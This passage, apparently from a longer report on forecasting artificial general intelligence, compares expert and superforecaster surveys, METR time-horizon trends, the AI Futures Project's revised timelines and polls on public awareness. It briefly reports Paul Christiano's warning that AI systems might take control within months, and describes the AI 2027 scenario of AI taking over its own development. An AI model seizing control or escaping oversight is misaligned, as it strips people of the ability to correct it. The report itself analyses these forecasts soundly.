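*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, uses that second reading. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition does not require deployment. Language models wrote most of the first draft, but RAND's researchers checked and revised it and still missed the distinction, so a survey respondent in a hurry could miss it too.

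The forecast date depends heavily on which question researchers are asked. The 2047 date for AGI comes from the question that produced earlier dates. When Grace announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she acknowledged that her main date was biased because it left out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey and estimated a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

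### The newer survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
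|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier each time, and the gap between them has narrowed. The first survey, in 2016, put the HLMI date at 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years away.

When researchers keep moving a forecast in the same direction, they have probably been too slow to respond to the evidence. If they could have foreseen giving an earlier date, they should have given it already. But there have been only four surveys, and the pattern could also reflect one large surprise, the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved most.

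The answers in the newest survey were already old when it came out. Respondents gave them three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and well before AI agents could do hours of work alone. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Researchers at those companies know the most about unreleased models, although they also have the strongest financial interest in the technology.

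### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has collected more recent forecasts. In 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. One early survey included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks) and 58 superforecasters, people with a long measured record of accurate predictions. The panel also includes members of the public.

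The institute chose the experts for their standing, so they are not a random sample of any profession. About a quarter of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began. The mix of professions probably has little effect on the results, because the institute found no systematic differences between the four in its first three surveys.

The panel gave its dates for AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

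- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is strict. A system that was superb at law, medicine and programming but mediocre at running a school would not meet it. The internal system that Altman expects OpenAI to have by the end of 2026 would also fall short unless the company sold it.

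The institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

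In most respects HLMI is harder to achieve than the institute's AGI. It includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and has to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave it an earlier date, 2042. The institute also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it, which may explain some of the difference. But the comparison suggests that these dates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues estimate that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition.

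### From "if it happens" to "when"

The panel's experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, but they put a 20% chance on its not doing so. Multiplying each of their conditional figures by 0.8 gives the overall probability, which is 40% for 2050.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
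| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so if it rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

These results are only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. The median of a set of products is not always the product of the medians. For example, the three members of a panel might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 40%, 80% and 100%. Their conditional chances of AGI by 2050 might be 20%, 50% and 90%, not necessarily in the same order.

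| Chance before 2100 | First case: conditional chance by 2050 | Overall | Second case: conditional chance by 2050 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **20%** | **50%** | **50%** |

In both cases the separate medians are 80% and 50%, the same as for the real experts. Multiplying them gives 40%, but the true median is 20% in one case and 50% in the other. Calculating the exact figure would require the panelists' individual answers.

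### Predicting a vote

The institute's wording has caused a dispute. In its first survey, in summer 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that an expected share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the others to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress.

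According to the update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a writer using the name titotal published a detailed account of the error and discussed it with the institute. The institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected statement is much weaker evidence of how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

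That error does not affect the AGI dates. In the eighth survey the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so its 80% is a probability. But it is the probability that panelists will vote a certain way, and they might recognise AGI late or never agree about it. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2040. The panel might also declare AGI too early, after an impressive product launch.

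The institute asks about votes because nobody can directly measure whether AGI exists, and a vote gives it a result to score the forecasts against. This is useful because people can disagree about the same model, as OpenAI's president and the organisation behind a leading test of general intelligence did over GPT-6 Astra. The institute's definition at least includes numbers, so its panelists will have less room to disagree than people who argue about the word "AGI" alone.

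### What the panel had seen

The panel's views had changed only slightly by the spring of 2026. The institute twice asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

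Most of the year's largest advances came after the panel gave its dates in April and May. At that point, Anthropic had announced Mythos but had not put it on general sale, OpenAI had not released GPT-6 Astra, and AI had not solved any of the famous problems it solved that autumn. The institute has published two later surveys, but *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers dangers such as cybercrime and mass deaths, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits such as longer lives. The panel's earlier dates are therefore still its latest.

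### A forecast that came due early

One of the panel's questions has since been answered. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from August and September 2025 that asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

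About a year later, in September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November, so two of the seven problems were solved within fifteen months of the survey.

In one sense the panel did well, because its median forecast gave the event a 60% chance and the event happened. A standard score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better. The median forecast scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The most doubtful quarter of the panel scored 0.49 or worse.

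The panel's timing was much further off. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would mean the panel gave about a 6% chance to what happened in the first year (0.94^15 is about 0.4). The panel's actual figure was probably lower, since most people would expect AI to have a better chance in the 2030s than in 2026.

Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he calls his estimate "woefully off". The wider research community was even further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

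Several other forecasts were also too low, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the first miss. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a test of competitive programming by the same date, well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

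The forecasts of AI's effect on the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They expected people to use AI for about 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

The panel's date for AGI should probably be earlier than the late 2050s, but this mixed record makes it hard to know by how many years. Its members have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them. AGI, on the institute's definition, also requires a system to do well at management, teaching and every other kind of office work. There is less evidence for those, and the Millennium Prize problems cover only mathematics.

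### The forecasters who moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, made the sharpest forecast revisions of late 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years.

The group uses two thresholds. A *superhuman AI researcher* can take over AI research, and a *top-expert-dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work. The second threshold is close to the panel's definition of AGI, but it does not require the AI to be on sale or stay below a certain cost.

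Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then slightly earlier. When his group published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the most likely single year, although its members' 50% dates were later. In December 2025 he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his new forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. At that time, the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

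Three months later they revised their forecasts much more. All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz collected these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

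The main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR on research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Benchmark results had also been improving faster, which Kokotajlo had thought about 4% likely.

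Doubling the speed of research would not by itself explain Lifland's new date. In November 2026, the start of 2030 was a little over three years away. Doing the same research twice as fast would take until about the middle of 2028, and doing it three times as fast would take until the end of 2027. The real calculation is more complicated because his earlier forecast also allowed for some acceleration. But to reach 2027, the speed-up probably has to keep growing, and METR's estimate of the current rate can't show that it will.

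Others who responded to the METR report were also alarmed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, said AI was on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible. He also complains that much of the news was old, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

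The AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel now disagree widely. The project's lowest estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 is 35%, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of a similar system by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, so some of its members may have changed their minds too, but their estimates would have to have risen a lot in that time to close the gap.

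### Reasons for later dates

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, is less certain than Kokotajlo. In June 2026 he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander thinks AI already has the raw intelligence for most such jobs but is held back by confusion, invented facts and a poor grasp of its own situation. If those weaknesses keep shrinking at the present rate, AGI would arrive at the early end of his range.

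He gives several reasons why it might not. The best human work could be much harder to match than average work, because models have less of it to learn from. Models might need to keep learning on the job in a way that written notes can't replace. He expects a shortage of computing power from about 2028, which could slow research more than optimists assume.

Alexander separates the date of AGI from the date when it changes most people's work. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, because companies have to learn to use it and regulators may object. Someone who takes AGI to mean a transformed economy could therefore agree with him about the technology and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

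Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, made both kinds of argument in January 2026. He said many people had moved their dates later over the previous year after seeing how uneven AI's abilities were, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He argued that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have many more practical skills, and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. The first argument is weaker now because models have since become much better at long practical tasks. The second is almost as strong as it was, because AI has had little effect on employment so far.

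Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, which is a reason to trust Marcus less about mathematics, but it doesn't show that Marcus is wrong about AGI.

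Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such a system to quickly build much better ones, leading to superintelligence within months or a few years. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected slower progress. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

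Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have been completed, so forecasters can't yet be judged on their track record, and that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Shorter-term predictions are a poor substitute for that record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025's developments slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

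## Forecasts drawn from measured trends

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date for AGI. Forecasts based on trends are easier to check because they follow visible steps. The forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, fits a curve to its growth, picks a level to represent AGI, and calculates when the curve will reach it. The choice made at each step can move the date by years.

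### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work by itself. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

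METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

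METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The rounded figures in the first three columns below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
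|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

### From a trend to a date

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its results. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. An eight-hour working day is 2.58 times as long, or about 1.4 doublings.

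The dates below start from that measurement. They use METR's seven-month doubling time and two shorter estimates from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): four months from Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Eli Lifland. They count a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
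| 80 hours (two weeks' work) | 4.7 | December 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | 9.3 | June 2029 | November 2029 | October 2031 |

Forecasters on the institute's LEAP panel expected the eight-hour horizon much later. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an even chance of reaching it by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

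The experts' short-term forecasts were much closer to the trend. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling time of about seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 would mean little more than one doubling in four years. Either the experts expected growth to slow sharply, or they read the eight-hour question as more demanding because it asked about tasks of eight hours *or more*. The two medians may also come from different people. Mythos had almost reached the 3.4 hours forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

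Some models may already have an 80% horizon longer than eight hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, among the models METR has tested, a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates based on this relationship imply a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models in autumn 2026 and about six for Google's. If the OpenAI figure is right, the four-month trend was accurate and the panel's experts forecast the eight-hour mark about four years too late.

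The longer horizons in the table also depend on each doubling taking the same time. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a year-long horizon in June 2028 instead of June 2029. By September 2029, the horizon would be infinite. AI that speeds up its own development might produce a curve like this. But METR found that steady doubling fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

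### How firm the trend is

Measurements of the best models have become very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or 15 to 25 months of progress at the rates above. The model solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could hardly tell where its limit was. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now calls any result above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. The problem is common. Sarma and colleagues point out that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years.

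A doubling also isn't a fixed amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But models crossed most of this easier range in the period between GPT-4 and o1, when doublings were slowest, so the easier range doesn't explain the faster doublings since then, which have been on harder tasks.

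Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real ones. It also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it tests have less background knowledge than someone who does the work every day. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too. The dates in the table would then be later by one doubling time, or four to seven months, but the growth rate would be the same.

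*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

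### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, combines several trends in one model. The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later milestones are a top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

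The model links the milestones through recursive self-improvement, which begins with AI doing more of the coding. The group measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. A new method that gives the same results with half the compute counts as a doubling.

The group originally used METR's time horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, but it had to guess how long a horizon such a system would need. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon would be enough. They now give most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

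In the simplest version of their method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. They subtract one because an uplift of one means AI isn't helping. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of today's uplift.

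| Uplift today | Where the estimate comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | The top of the range in a METR study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its study underestimated uplift, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it. But even the large gap between these estimates changes the forecast date by only about 20 months. The full model predicts faster growth later, because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

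A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously biased these choices towards its existing views, though it tried to make them before looking at the results.

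How much AI will speed up research is also disputed. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, for some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it did in 2018–24. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed. With so few participants, these numbers are only suggestive.

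### How the group's dates have moved

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have missed something.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. After some press coverage of the change, the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) to correct what it saw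 as misunderstandings.

The group reversed much of the delay within about three months. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, because METR's trend had been faster than they expected and coding agents had become much more useful. The August update changed little, but in November the group moved its dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Quoting only their medians leaves out most of the forecast. Such wide ranges reflect how little anyone knows, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years could show that they were wrong.

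### How earlier forecasts did

Short-term forecasts are easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted AI's progress to the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much sooner than most researchers did.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
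| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

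Respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, except on hacking, where AI improved faster than they expected. Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half and greatly overestimated public concern. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

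Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 and two of his colleagues finished in the top 16, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents were right about benchmarks, but this doesn't show that HLMI is on track for 2030, which the post suggests as a naive reading, because respondents who expected HLMI later did just as well. One reason is that forecasters disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. According to Epoch AI, this is the main reason Ege Erdil, who puts less weight on benchmarks and thinks AGI is decades away, differs from Lifland.

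Several forecasts for 2026 have turned out too low. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast "much too conservative" (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Events have moved more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, at 70–90% of its pace by the project's own estimate in August. China had not merged its AI projects into one, as it does in the scenario, and the public was paying less attention.

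### Benchmarks and real work

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. This includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

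METR found a similar weakness when it asked six earlier models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. It calculated the budget above which a human would be better value than the AI. That budget was about $3,300 for the best model and zero for some others, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

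Reliability is one reason for the difference between benchmarks and work. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR's curve can be used to estimate roughly how much shorter the horizon would be at higher success rates. If Mythos had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, β is about 0.84. Its 95% horizon would then be half an hour and its 99% horizon about four minutes. METR hasn't measured horizons at such high success rates, because it would need many more short tasks, but expects them to grow at a similar rate. Requiring 99% success instead of 80% would therefore delay any date in the earlier table by about five and a half doublings, or 22 to 38 months.

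The forecast date also depends on the range of work AGI must do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AGI has to do every office job well, its date depends on the job where AI is furthest behind. If AI's horizon in a job were a hundredth as long but grew at the same rate, catching up would take another 6.6 doublings, or 27 to 47 months.

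AI might not improve at other work at the same rate as it does at software, because developers can train it most easily on work that a computer can check. A computer can't easily check whether someone has chosen a good research direction or managed people well, and the results may take years to appear. This is the best reason to doubt that the arrival of AGI can be forecast from a software benchmark.

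People who expect AGI soon reply that the gap keeps closing, and OpenAI's figures partly support them. In March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI reported in November that by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. On those figures, the length of task its agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, on real work and not just a benchmark. Progress was uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

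Naam draws the opposite conclusion by looking at higher reliability. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR's human times may explain up to a factor of ten, because an expert who knows the project works faster than a newcomer, but a gap of three to four times would remain. OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trends predicted. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are eliminating mistakes on easy ones. A company could then give its agents much longer projects and still need people to check nearly everything they produced.

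## What the public knows and expects

The claim also holds that most people don't know companies are trying to build AGI. People may have heard of AI but not AGI, know the term but not the companies' plans, or know the plans but have no view on when the companies will succeed. Pollsters often ask whether people have heard of AI, and a few have asked when advanced AI will arrive, but they have hardly tested whether people know the term or the plans.

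### Hearing of AI and knowing the vocabulary

In February 2026, 96% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who said "a lot" was 48%, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. About half of adults did not use chatbots.

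Answers to this kind of question are only a rough guide to what people know. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,240 Americans reported twice, a few months apart, how much they had heard about AI. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. People also rate their own knowledge quite highly. In March 2026, 45% of US adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

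They do less well when a pollster tests them. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT "are built on LLMs" and asked what the letters stood for. 34% knew that they meant "large language model", 48% were not sure, and the other 18% were presumably wrong. The share who knew was 41% among people who used AI every day, 60% among the youngest adults and 18% among Baby Boomers.

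Polls that test the term AGI in the same way are hard to find. The result for LLM suggests that many people would not know AGI either, but it can't show how many. People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, while a majority knew that it can give wrong answers.

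### Whether people know what the companies want

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they already knew that companies are trying to build AGI. The closest evidence comes from *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), for which Alvarez, Clark and Halsey showed 2,187 registered US voters a list of companies in March 2026 and asked which they had heard of. The list included an invented company, Moros, to catch people who ticked names carelessly.

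| Company | Share who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon | 96% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Nvidia | 54% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 42% |
| xAI | 15% |
| Moros (invented) | 1.8% |

About a quarter of voters had never heard of OpenAI, so they probably don't know what it is trying to build. More than half had not heard of Anthropic, even though its dispute with the Pentagon was in the news that month. Voters with postgraduate degrees were 26 percentage points more likely to know of Anthropic than those who had not gone beyond high school. Awareness among all adults may be lower, since registered voters tend to follow the news more closely. But Anthropic is probably better known now, after the largest share sale in history.

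People can recognise a company's name without knowing that it aims to build AGI. Nearly everyone has heard of Google, but mostly because they use its products. A person could also know that "the ChatGPT company" wants to build a machine as clever as people without recognising the name OpenAI.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, came closest to testing whether the public knows what leading AI companies are trying to build. However, it first described "expert-level AI" and told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working to develop" it. This was sensible preparation for questions about policy, but it made it impossible to find out who already knew. A survey could settle the matter by asking people what these companies are trying to build before telling them anything. Until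 one does, the claim that most people don't know is plausible but untested.

### The public and the experts on the same questions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to the public, experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel.

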